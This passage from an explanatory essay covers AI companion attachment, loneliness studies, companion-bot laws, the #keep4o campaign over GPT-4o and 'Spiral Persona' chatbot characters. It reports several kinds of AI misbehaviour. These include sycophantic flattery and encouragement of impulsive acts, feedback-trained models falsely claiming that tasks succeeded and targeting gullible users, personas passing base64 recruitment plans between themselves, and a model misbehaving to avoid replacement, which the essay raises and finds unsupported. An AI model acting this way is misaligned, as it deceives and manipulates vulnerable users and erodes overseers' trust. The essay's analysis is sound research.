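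In another experiment, users expected to mourn more if an update let the companion talk to thousands of people at once and fall in love with hundreds of them, even though they agreed that the new version was more capable.

Surveys of Replika users suggest that some become deeply attached to their companion. On average, 101 users rated their relationship with it as closer and more satisfying than their relationship with a close friend, but less so than with a close relative. Another 120 users expected to mourn losing it more than losing a favourite brand, car or app, but less than losing a pet. Both groups were volunteers from Replika's online communities, and many regarded the companion as their partner, so the results describe devoted users rather than typical ones.

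On 24 March 2023, seven weeks after the Italian order, Replika let people who had joined before February restore the earlier version. This gave attached users back a persona that the company had withdrawn. Their anger mattered to Replika's income because the company depended on subscriptions and found most of its customers by word of mouth. ChatGPT users later also campaigned for the return of a withdrawn model, GPT-4o.

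### Loneliness and dependence

In the best-known trial of chatbots and loneliness, Fang and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly. Every group used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused both changes.

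Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, though one person averaged nearly 28. Those who used it more tended to be lonelier, more dependent and less sociable at the end, even after accounting for how they were at the start. But participants chose how much time to spend, so the extra use may not have caused these differences. A bad month could lead someone both to talk to a chatbot more and to see friends less.

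A feature can increase use without increasing dependence. People whom the researchers assigned to the expressive voice talked to it for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those assigned to text. But among people who spent the same amount of time, those with the expressive voice were less dependent than those with text.

A larger trial at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute varied how friendly a model was. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of one model, from cold and formal to very warm. They did this with a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to shift its behaviour. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to have a short conversation with one version every weekday for four weeks.

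At first, people found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points out of 100, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But people grew more attached over the weeks. They reported more sadness at the end of conversations as time went on, and more with the warm versions than with the cold ones. They also felt less and less understood.

At the end of the month, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the chatbot, twice the odds among people who had talked to it only once. The researchers classified 23% of participants as having come to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate that this would happen to one extra person for every 11 who had emotional conversations with a warm version instead of political conversations with a cold one. The warm versions had no measurable effect on mental health or social life.

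A moderately warm version produced the most attachment, and the warmest put people off. Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations made little difference, although participants clearly noticed it. Memory may matter more after a year than after a month. Because the appeal fades, a company that trains its models on users' first impressions will probably make them warmer and more flattering than people will want a few weeks later.

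Some newer studies cover longer periods. Zhang and colleagues found that people who kept up intensive use of Character.AI had slightly lower well-being after a year, mainly because they spent less time with others in person. The effects were very small, and 63% of participants dropped out, so this is weak evidence of harm. 404 Media describes a twelve-month study of more than 2,000 people that linked heavier chatbot use with loneliness.

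In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Kraut and Yang (2026) report an experiment in which 625 ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for one day or 14 days. The 14-day group became slightly less lonely and spent more time with other people, partly because they asked people for help they would otherwise have got from AI. Because 84% of participants mainly used AI for productivity, the experiment doesn't show how people cope without an AI companion.

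### Why some studies find that companions help

The strongest case for companions comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), another study led by De Freitas. Participants talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Their loneliness fell after every session and was lower than a control group's on four of the seven days. But loneliness fell in the control group too, and the analysis left out everyone who missed a day, which may have removed people who got little from the chats.

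Other trials found no such benefit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people who used a companion for three weeks were no less lonely than people who played word games. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 new students there. Those who texted a randomly chosen fellow student became less lonely, while those who texted a supportive chatbot did no better than those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, points out that the students with a human partner had met that partner briefly beforehand, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier chats.

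Timing probably explains much of the disagreement, because someone can feel better right after a conversation and be no less lonely a month later. Kirk and colleagues found both results in the same people. The warm versions improved their mood after each conversation but did not improve their health over the month. The short-term effect may be enough to keep a persona running, because people decide whether to open an app based on how they feel that evening.

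The chatbot's design also matters. The same review cites a six-week study in which students who used a wellness companion reported better well-being than students who didn't. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, another review, finds more randomised evidence for chatbots that deliver a structured therapy than for open-ended companions. Good results for therapy chatbots are little evidence that an app that earns money from long conversations would help its users.

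The choice of participants can bias the results in either direction. Surveys of devoted users include people a companion has helped but leave out those who tried one and gave up. Trials that assign a chatbot to people who never wanted one may miss a benefit to the lonely people who seek one out. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), which draws on the OpenAI and MIT trial, makes this argument in its title. But people who seek out a companion may also be the most likely to become dependent on it. A more informative trial would recruit people who are about to sign up for a companion app and ask half to wait a few months.

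### The rules that now apply

Twelve American states have passed laws on companion chatbots, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI, and to have a procedure for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and directing the user to help. New York's law gives companies no additional duties toward minors.

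California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, with a few exceptions such as customer service bots. It probably covers some general-purpose chatbots too. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that a company that knows a user is a minor must remind them to take a break every three hours and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content.

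A second California law, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, replaces these rules for minors. Most of its duties start on 1 July 2027. Companies will have to determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child. For children, push notifications and memory across conversations must be off by default. Both are among the main ways apps bring people back, though the Oxford trial suggests that turning off memory may do less than legislators hope.

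Telling people that a companion is an AI is unlikely to weaken their attachment, since the Replika users who felt closer to it than to a friend knew it was an AI. Rules against manipulation should help more. All the state laws except New York's and Rhode Island's have extra protections for minors, generally including measures against emotional manipulation and features designed to maximise use. A reply that begs a child not to leave could break such a rule, but adults mostly have no equivalent protection.

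Some of the regulation is still unfinished. Colorado's attorney general published draft rules for that state's law in August 2026, and California's standards for checking ages on the web were due by the end of the year. Families have also sued AI companies after the deaths of young users. Italy's order against Replika, made under data protection law, shows that a regulator can change a companion within days and that its users may suffer much of the resulting harm.

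Which products these laws cover will matter as much as what the laws require. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies are trying to get some of their key products exempted from state rules. A third of the British adults in the Oxford trial had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year. Of those, 68% had used a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a companion app.

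## The campaign to keep GPT-4o running

Most people who turn to AI for company use general-purpose chatbots, and GPT-4o is the clearest case of users getting more computing time for one. OpenAI released the model in May 2024. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) puts its time as the default in ChatGPT at 451 days. OpenAI withdrew it in August 2025, restored it within days after users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and kept it in ChatGPT for about six more months. The model gained no new permissions. OpenAI never released its weights, so users could not run copies themselves and could only try to persuade the company to keep running it.

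### The over-agreeable update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users and flattered them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

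OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal (a score used in training) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

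OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and liked it, while some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users, and later called this the wrong decision. Measuring whether people like a model can't show that it is pleasing them too much.

The April version lasted only a few days, and the model that people defended in August was a different one. But OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in its training more generally, and it had already changed GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness several times before the April update. The episode is therefore evidence of how the company shaped the model, though it doesn't show how much users' ratings contributed to the character they grew fond of.

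### Withdrawal, return and retirement

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025. Its release notes, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted, listed eight older models that it would remove from ChatGPT at the launch. Existing conversations would open in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent, and users got no transition period.

A day later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o. In a statement that Willison reproduced, he added that the company would watch usage when deciding how long to offer older models. The following week, GPT-4o became a standard option for all paying customers, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

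Wu recounts that in September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a conversation about a sensitive or emotional topic, whichever model the user had chosen. So even after GPT-4o returned, people who valued it for emotional support could not be sure of reaching it in the conversations where they most wanted it.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company wrote that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models were now warmer and gave users more ways to adjust their manner. Of the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had reported in April 2025, 0.1% would be half a million people. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying customers, so most users could not choose it and the percentage understates its appeal.

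The retirement went ahead on the planned date. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers kept access to GPT-4o until 3 April in Custom GPTs, which are chatbots that users configure for particular tasks.

Some versions of GPT-4o also remained in the API, the service through which programmers pay to use OpenAI's models in their own software. Wu reports that on 17 February OpenAI removed the version that was updated to match the GPT-4o in ChatGPT. *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026), from the technology site Digital Matters, reported that the oldest remaining version, from May 2024, was due to shut down on 23 October 2026. The site's *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date for GPT-4o's removal from the API.

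### How approval can become agreement

A developer can make a model sycophantic without intending to. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) mathematically analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of replies and say which they prefer. The developer uses their choices to build a reward model, which predicts how much people will like any reply. Further training then makes replies that the reward model scores highly more likely, while keeping the model being trained fairly close to its earlier behaviour.

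In idealised form, the chance of reply y to prompt x after training is proportional to

π(y | x) × e^(β·r(x, y))

where π(y | x) is its chance before training, r is its reward and β measures how hard the training pushes.

Training can turn a mild preference among raters into a consistent habit in the model. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time before training, and people prefer the agreeing reply to a correction in 60% of comparisons. Under the usual model of such choices, the agreeing reply earns a reward higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. If all agreeing replies score alike, and so do all corrections, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β, where a larger β means that training favors high-reward replies more strongly. The model then agrees 39% of the time with β at 1, 76% with β at 5, and 96% with β at 10.

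The effect is small in a model that almost never agrees with false beliefs before training, and it reverses if people reward corrections more than agreement. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement and that the models' behaviour shifted to match. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, calculated to be just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising.

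Thumbs-up ratings have further biases. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the training of a chatbot already in public use, found that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, and seldom give one to a clarifying question. A model trained directly on such ratings can learn to flatter people and to give long answers when it should ask what they mean. The chatbot's developers used predicted ratings only as one of several scores for ranking possible replies.

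Agreement alone doesn't make people defend a model, but users' own choices can add to its effect. Those who like the model's manner talk to it more, confide in it and arrange their work around how it behaves, while those who dislike it switch to another model. When the company wants to withdraw it, the remaining users are the ones with the most to lose. This can happen even if training never rewards the model for staying in service. The explanation fits GPT-4o, but it remains uncertain because nobody has compared GPT-4o with a version trained without users' ratings.

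### Experiments with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested how far this kind of training could go. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

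In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and approved of replies that supported them. The model behaved responsibly before training, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging them. In another setting, the model tried to book trips and failed, but the user couldn't see the failures. It learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

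The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users manipulable. These users' descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and only they rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give them that encouragement while still giving the other 98% sensible advice. It did so even when the manipulable users were not described as gullible, as long as something else in their descriptions set them apart.

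Neither remedy the researchers tried worked reliably. They mixed in ordinary safety training, up to 75% of the data, with little effect. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training stopped the lies in the booking setting, but the model being trained began talking users out of their trips instead. Scores on standard sycophancy tests often changed little, and they did not change at all when 2% of users were manipulable.

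Williams and colleagues used simulated users instead of real people, for ethical and practical reasons, and designed them to reward bad replies. Their experiments show what training on such ratings can do, but not how many people give them.

A later experiment suggests that targeting depends on what the model can learn about each user. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) used a published method for training empathetic chatbots that rewards the model based on a simulated user's emotional reaction. In the standard set-up, about a quarter of the simulated users privately want to hear they did nothing wrong. The researchers varied this share from none to half, then tested the models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

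Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. Training without approval-seeking users hardly changed that figure, but it rose by three or four points for every ten percentage points added to the share of such users. The model could still distinguish good behaviour from bad as well as before, but its threshold for endorsing a poster was lower. Endorsement of at-fault posters rose almost as much when they asked to hear if they were wrong (11 points) as when they didn't (13 points).

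When the training conversations stated what each user wanted, the model instead endorsed at least 96% of the people who asked for approval, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with the rest. ChatGPT lies somewhere between this case and the one where the conversations left that information out, because its memory feature can give the model a good deal of information about a user. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

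Zhang and Xie's team also used simulated users, but tested released chatbots that others had trained for empathy. Five of the six usable chatbots were more likely than the original models to endorse posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. A minority who want approval can therefore affect the replies everyone else receives.

### What the campaigners wrote

The first large wave of posts came in the days around the withdrawal. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts that used the #keep4o hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. They came from only 381 accounts. About 13% of the posts described dependence on GPT-4o for work, and 27% described an emotional attachment. These figures include the 6% that described both.

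One user who ran a creative business called the model a partner and its removal a huge blow. Others mourned it as a friend or wrote that it had helped them through anxiety and depression. More than half of the posts fitted none of Lai's categories, so the percentages don't split the whole campaign into people who used the model for work and people who grieved for it.

Lai argues that losing the choice of model helped turn private complaints into a protest about rights. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% also used the language of rights or fair treatment, compared with 15% of other posts. The figure was 52% among posts that described the change as forced, though there were only 31 of these. Lai found no clear link between mentioning a loss of choice and expressing grief or betrayal.

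This supports Lai's account but can't establish it, because word lists identified both kinds of language in the same posts, and complaining about losing a choice is already close to talking about rights. Lost choice also doesn't explain why the campaign formed around GPT-4o, when OpenAI had withdrawn seven other models on the same day. GPT-4o had long been the default, so far more people had time to get used to it, which may explain part of the difference.

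Reactions also differed by language. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) examined 150 posts from the first 48 hours, mostly on X. Attachment was the main theme of 78% of the Japanese posts (58 of 74) and 38% of the English ones (29 of 76). English speakers more often joked, insulted the company or criticised its decisions.

Naito attributes the contrast to a stronger sense in Japan that the self depends on its relationships, but the study didn't test that explanation. Its method may have exaggerated attachment, since it put ambiguous posts in the more emotional category. The contrast is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference between the two groups of posts, but Japanese users in general weren't necessarily twice as attached.

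Wu followed the hashtag for much longer, from August 2025 to March 2026, and collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages. They came from 6,270 accounts, an average of about ten posts each. Activity peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February. Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts by topic, reason and demand. Of these, 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing its treatment, with up to two reasons counted per post.

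| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, comfort or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The model's manner and the quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| Lack of an adequate replacement | 28% |
| The public interest and ethics | 25% |
| Personal help and a shared history of work | 11% |

The exact shares are provisional, because Wu has checked only 200 posts for this question and agreement between the models and a human was moderate for several categories. The broad mixture of reasons is more certain. The campaign included many ordinary customer complaints, though from outside it looks like mass infatuation.

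The campaigners argued that they had built something valuable with the model and that OpenAI destroyed it without asking them. They had paid for a service that let them choose. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. They regarded the replacements as worse at what they cared about, and resented the suggestion that they were addicts or deluded. Of the 27,560 posts that made a demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% asked for access to GPT-4o, and about 1% asked for compensation or another specific remedy.

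Some users felt that OpenAI had broken its word. One subscriber's *Timeline of events regarding the removal and brief return of GPT-4o*, posted on OpenAI's forum, describes a written assurance from customer support in June 2025 that OpenAI would not remove any existing model when GPT-5 arrived. That is one person's account, but it is clear that OpenAI gave no warning before removing GPT-4o in August.

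### Trying to recreate a companion

Wu found that only 2.3% of posts were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. When an earlier companion app, Soulmate, shut down, some users tried to rebuild their companions on other services. GPT-4o's users more often believed that this was impossible. One wrote of a companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

If that user was right, most of Rui's character was in the model's weights, not his instructions and memories. Feelings of loss can't settle this, because a person who knows the model has changed may notice differences they would otherwise miss. A fairer test would have users talk to the old and new versions without knowing which was which.

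Users with some technical skill could partly restore a companion through the API by connecting a fixed, dated version of GPT-4o to another chat program and supplying the companion's instructions. But according to Wu, OpenAI never released a dated version of the later model that ChatGPT users knew, so the closest one was from November 2024.

OpenAI also tried to reproduce GPT-4o's appeal. It wrote that feedback from the model's supporters had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had improved personalities and settings for warmth and enthusiasm. A company can therefore retire a model but keep its popular manner in a new one. This did little for the campaigners who wanted one particular companion, but their preferences may have influenced what hundreds of millions of other people use.

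### Whether the newer models had less empathy

Many campaigners complained that the replacements were cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this complaint in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. They wrote 14 emotionally difficult conversations, ran each five times with three OpenAI models, and had an AI judge score all 2,100 replies out of 10.

| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
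| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The small differences in empathy could easily be due to chance. The newer models were better at recognising a crisis but more likely to give advice best left to a professional. In a conversation with a child who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising a crisis in the early exchanges, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8.

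These results don't show that the campaigners imagined the change. The judge scored empathy by clinical standards, such as whether a reply acknowledged the user's feelings, and a reply can do that in a tone that a particular person dislikes. All three averages were close to the top of the scale, which leaves little room for differences to appear. GPT-5-mini was not the main replacement for GPT-4o for paying users. A scripted conversation of ten exchanges also has none of the shared history that the campaigners missed.

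### The case for retirement

OpenAI's public reasons for retiring GPT-4o were mostly practical. It said that few people still used the model, and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people used. But OpenAI had also raised a safety concern when it launched GPT-5, saying the new model reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o. In a November 2025 post, a member of its technical staff called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned", meaning that its behaviour didn't match what its makers should want, and hoped it would die soon. The post added to the campaigners' anger, and its author later deleted it.

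The most serious objections came from families and former users. On 6 November 2025, lawyers filed seven suits against OpenAI in California on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and was reviewing the filings. The Japanese case log 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう ("Let's remember who did what"), which summarises an Associated Press report on the claims, lists the suits as ongoing.

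More lawsuits have followed the retirement. Carroll's *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (2026), published in *Legal Newsline* in July, covers a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organisation that also worked on the November suits, announced three more suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Some of the later suits concern ChatGPT in general.

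These are allegations, and a model with hundreds of millions of users will have talked to many people in crisis whatever its design. The plaintiffs' case depends on whether GPT-4o made things worse. Its low scores in the self-harm conversation and OpenAI's own account of the April update are both consistent with that, but neither proves what happened to a particular person.

If the model was dangerous, its popularity was no reason to keep it. The people most attached to it may have been among those most at risk, and also those whom a sudden withdrawal would hurt most. The harm from a sudden withdrawal is a reason to retire the model gradually and with good support for users, but it doesn't justify keeping the model running indefinitely. The possible risk to these users also makes OpenAI's decision to restore the model in August harder to defend on safety grounds, although sending emotional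 conversations to other models may have reduced the danger.

### Whether the model caused the campaign

Some critics saw the protest as proof of the problem. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* summarises one man's argument that the model had become so good at pleasing people that it had led them to resist its retirement.

This is plausible in the sense that the model's manner, which training on approval probably helped shape, made people fond of it, and that fondness led some of them to protest. Customers of a popular café object to its closure for much the same reason. No public evidence supports the stronger claim that GPT-4o did something in order to stay in service.

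The studies of the campaign used public posts, not private conversations, so they can't rule out that the model encouraged some users to protest. GPT-4o probably also wrote some of the campaign's material, since Naito had to remove posts that looked AI-generated. But a chatbot that drafts a petition when its user asks for one is following an instruction. Pleas for its own survival would also be weak evidence that the model was trying to preserve itself, as with any persona, and OpenAI encouraged such dramatic writing when it asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy at the GPT-5 launch.

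Logs would be stronger evidence if they showed GPT-4o urging users to campaign when they had not mentioned its retirement. OpenAI could check its records for this without publishing anyone's messages. For now, users' choices and OpenAI's decisions are enough to explain what happened. Some users also spread mystical personas that ran on GPT-4o, but the #keep4o campaign does not depend on them.

### How retirement policies changed

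OpenAI gave users no transition period in August 2025 and 15 days' notice in January 2026. Fifteen days is probably not "plenty" for someone with a year of conversations to save or a working routine to rebuild. Programmers who use OpenAI's API generally get longer. OpenAI gave six months' notice for several image models due to shut down on 1 December 2026, according to its API retirement list. It has also promised advance warning before it removes models from the API.

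Users' attachment to GPT-4o delayed its retirement, but their campaign did not stop OpenAI from retiring other models. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026. In its *Model Release Notes* for 28 May, it announced the retirement of o3 and GPT-4.5, which it described as having limited usage.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted a different policy in November 2025. It promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences it expresses about future models, but did not promise to act on them. Its reasons included users' attachment to particular models, the value of old models for research, and the risk that a model might misbehave to avoid being replaced. The company also mentioned that models might have interests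 of their own.

Preserving a model's weights is much cheaper than keeping the model available, because a stored file needs only some disk space, while a public service needs expensive machines and staff. Anthropic's promise therefore means an old Claude model could return, but users who miss it can't talk to it while it is in storage. Some retired models may remain available, as Claude Opus 3 did for paying subscribers after Anthropic retired it in January 2026.

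GPT-4o's remaining supporters now want the model's weights, which neither company has offered. On 7 October 2026, a campaigner known as BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI publish them as an archive, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI, 2026) reported. Under the proposal, OpenAI would not have to release the training data or methods. BlueBeba complained that OpenAI considers the model too outdated to run but too valuable to release.

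Publishing the weights would let users keep their companions without OpenAI paying to serve the model. But OpenAI could not undo the release. Anyone with suitable hardware could run GPT-4o, remove its safeguards or train it to be more flattering, and OpenAI could no longer correct a fault for everyone in a day, as it did in April 2025.

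## Spiral Personas and the users who copied them

In the spring of 2025, Reddit users began to announce that their chatbots had woken up. They posted long texts about spirals, recursion and machine consciousness in the chatbots' names. Some also shared short prompts that strangers could use to awaken their own chatbots. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Adele Lopez (2025) called these chatbot characters Spiral Personas and argued that they were getting their users to do things that led to more such personas.

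The people Lopez describes did some of the copying themselves, so their case fits the idea of personas that spread by appeal better than that of the #keep4o campaigners, who asked one company to keep one model running.

### How Lopez found her cases

Lopez started from "AI psychosis", the popular name for delusions that develop in long conversations with a chatbot. She wanted to know what the chatbots were leading these people to do. She read hundreds of accounts, possibly thousands, mostly on Reddit, and recorded the cases by hand, without AI help, in case a model distorted the results. The work took most of a month, and she came to think that people with psychosis were the exception in a much larger group.

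TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026) reports her estimate of some 10,000 cases at one time during 2025, on Reddit and four other platforms. Her essay puts ChatGPT's daily users at 190 million, so the rate would be roughly one case per 19,000 users. The estimate is uncertain and presumably leaves out people who never posted.

Reading accounts this way can show that a pattern exists, but not what causes it, because Lopez had no control group. She lists three strong predictors: heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics; mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury; and an interest in mysticism. She was surprised that sexual or romantic role-play didn't seem to matter. Testing these predictors would require counting how common each one is among similar Reddit users whose chatbots never took on such a persona. Lopez also picked accounts because they fitted the pattern, so she might have missed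 chatbots with other themes, and some of the uniformity she reports comes from how she searched.

Press coverage adds little independent confirmation because it relies on Lopez's essay. For example, Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* relays a Rolling Stone report about a community sharing similar symbols and codes, but the Rolling Stone report also highlights Lopez's research.

### From awakening to loss of interest

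Lopez describes a typical case month by month, but warns that the timing varied a lot and that she ordered some phases for the sake of the story.

In April 2025, people with ordinary Reddit accounts, some of them long dormant, reported that ChatGPT had awakened or that an entity had emerged in it. In the few transcripts Lopez found, the user had often begun with a prompt from the internet. But *Parasitic AI*, an update Lopez wrote for CivAI in March 2026, says that the persona usually appeared without such a prompt.

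By May, the user is introducing the persona on several forums about AI sentience, with a short preface of their own and a long statement by the chatbot. They post less and less about their earlier interests. Users call themselves and the persona a "dyad", and the relationship often becomes romantic. Some users move the persona to another company's model, often because the chatbot suggested it.

In June the user starts a project, which may involve spreading prompts, setting up a forum or website, publishing a manifesto or campaigning for AI rights. One list of rights posted on Reddit had ten items, including existence, memory and refusal. In September 2025 Lopez called these projects a very consistent development, but in her 2026 update she put them at about 30% of cases. Projects are the main way a persona could gain copies beyond its own user, and most personas apparently never led to one.

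By July the chatbot was writing nearly everything the account posted. Users pasted one chatbot's replies into another's chat, so the two personas appeared to converse. "We are being used as copy and paste bots," one user joked. Moderators of ordinary forums soon removed such posts, and the removals often prompted users to start their own forums.

Interest faded from August, after OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o. Some people had recovered earlier, usually because the chatbot told them an obvious lie. By March 2026, about half of the accounts that Lopez followed had stopped posting about spirals. That is a loss of about 9% a month over seven months, compared with 2.3% a month among the Character.AI users in Zhang and Zhao's survey. The comparison is rough because those users had already stayed with their app for some time, and because people can stop posting about a persona but keep talking to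 it.

### Messages in symbols and code

Many of the posts contain strings of emojis and alchemical symbols, supposedly readable only by other AIs. Lopez asked several models to interpret one such message. Their answers shared vague themes such as openness, reflection and healing, though one model found no meaning in it. She concluded that the symbols conveyed something, but poorly. Her test is weak evidence even for that, because models asked to interpret symbols will usually find themes like reflection and healing, and she didn't try a random string of emojis for comparison.

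In another exchange, two personas switched to base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, which anyone can decode but few people can read at sight. Errors in the text suggest that the models did the encoding themselves, without software. The decoded messages included a pledge of non-violence and a publicity plan of three short posts a day on X, one Reddit comment a day and two longer articles a week. They also set out tasks for recruits, starting with pasting a prompt into several AI systems and reporting the results.

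Lopez presumes that the two users no longer knew what they were passing on. If so, they consented to relaying the messages but not to their contents. She doesn't report that anyone carried out the plan.

### What set it off

The vast majority of Lopez's cases began with GPT-4o, although other models could continue a persona that a user brought to them. GPT-4o had been available since May 2024, but she found almost no cases that fitted the full pattern before January 2025. She found a few after that, then a sharp increase at the start of April.

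Lopez considers three changes that OpenAI made to ChatGPT. She mainly suspects an update on 27 March, because the surge followed within days. On 10 April, ChatGPT gained the ability to remember past chats. Users credited this feature, but it arrived after the surge had begun, and Lopez doubts that OpenAI had tested it beforehand on enough people to explain the surge. The update that made ChatGPT over-agreeable came even later, in late April.

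Her only evidence here is the dates, and posts can multiply without any change in the model once people see others making the same announcement. Memory may still have kept cases going, since it lets a persona carry over into a new chat without effort by the user.

### Seeds and spores

A seed is a short prompt that people share so that other people's chatbots will take on a similar persona. Most of the seeds Lopez found describe or evoke the character, often in imitation computer code, and try to get the model to drop its usual manner. She considered most of them unremarkable, but one human-AI pair was spreading seeds with explicit instructions for replacing the user's basic beliefs about what exists.

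A spore is a stored description of a particular persona, used to restart it elsewhere. It serves much the same purpose as an OpenClaw agent's persona files. Users shared guides that people without technical skill could follow to make spores. Most kept their spores for themselves, but a few distributed them widely. Lopez, who had warned about the personas, also began collecting spores in encrypted form and invited users to send her theirs. She hopes to run the personas in their own community if she gets funding.

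Lopez tried a few of these seed texts on GPT-5, and about half produced a persona of the right kind. One commenter on her essay described a short string of symbols that brought back the same persona on GPT-4o, Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, drifted back to their normal manner.

That looks like faithful copying, but other evidence suggests the models produced the character themselves. GPT-4o could take it on without a seed. According to TechRepublic, Lopez also induced similar behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google whose training data ended in August 2024, before the craze. The same article cites Anthropic research in which emotional disclosures and philosophical talk about a model's identity moved open-weight models away from their usual assistant persona, while coding and writing tasks moved them much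 less. People who had the same kind of conversation with the same model may have ended up with the same character independently.

This is what Claidière and colleagues call attraction. One commenter makes a similar comparison with prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. A prion passes on very little information because the other proteins could already take that shape. Lopez also noticed that some users were upset to find "their" insights in other people's posts and suspected theft. She takes this as a sign that the themes arose independently, and it is also a reason to doubt that people were passing them on.

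### How few people followed

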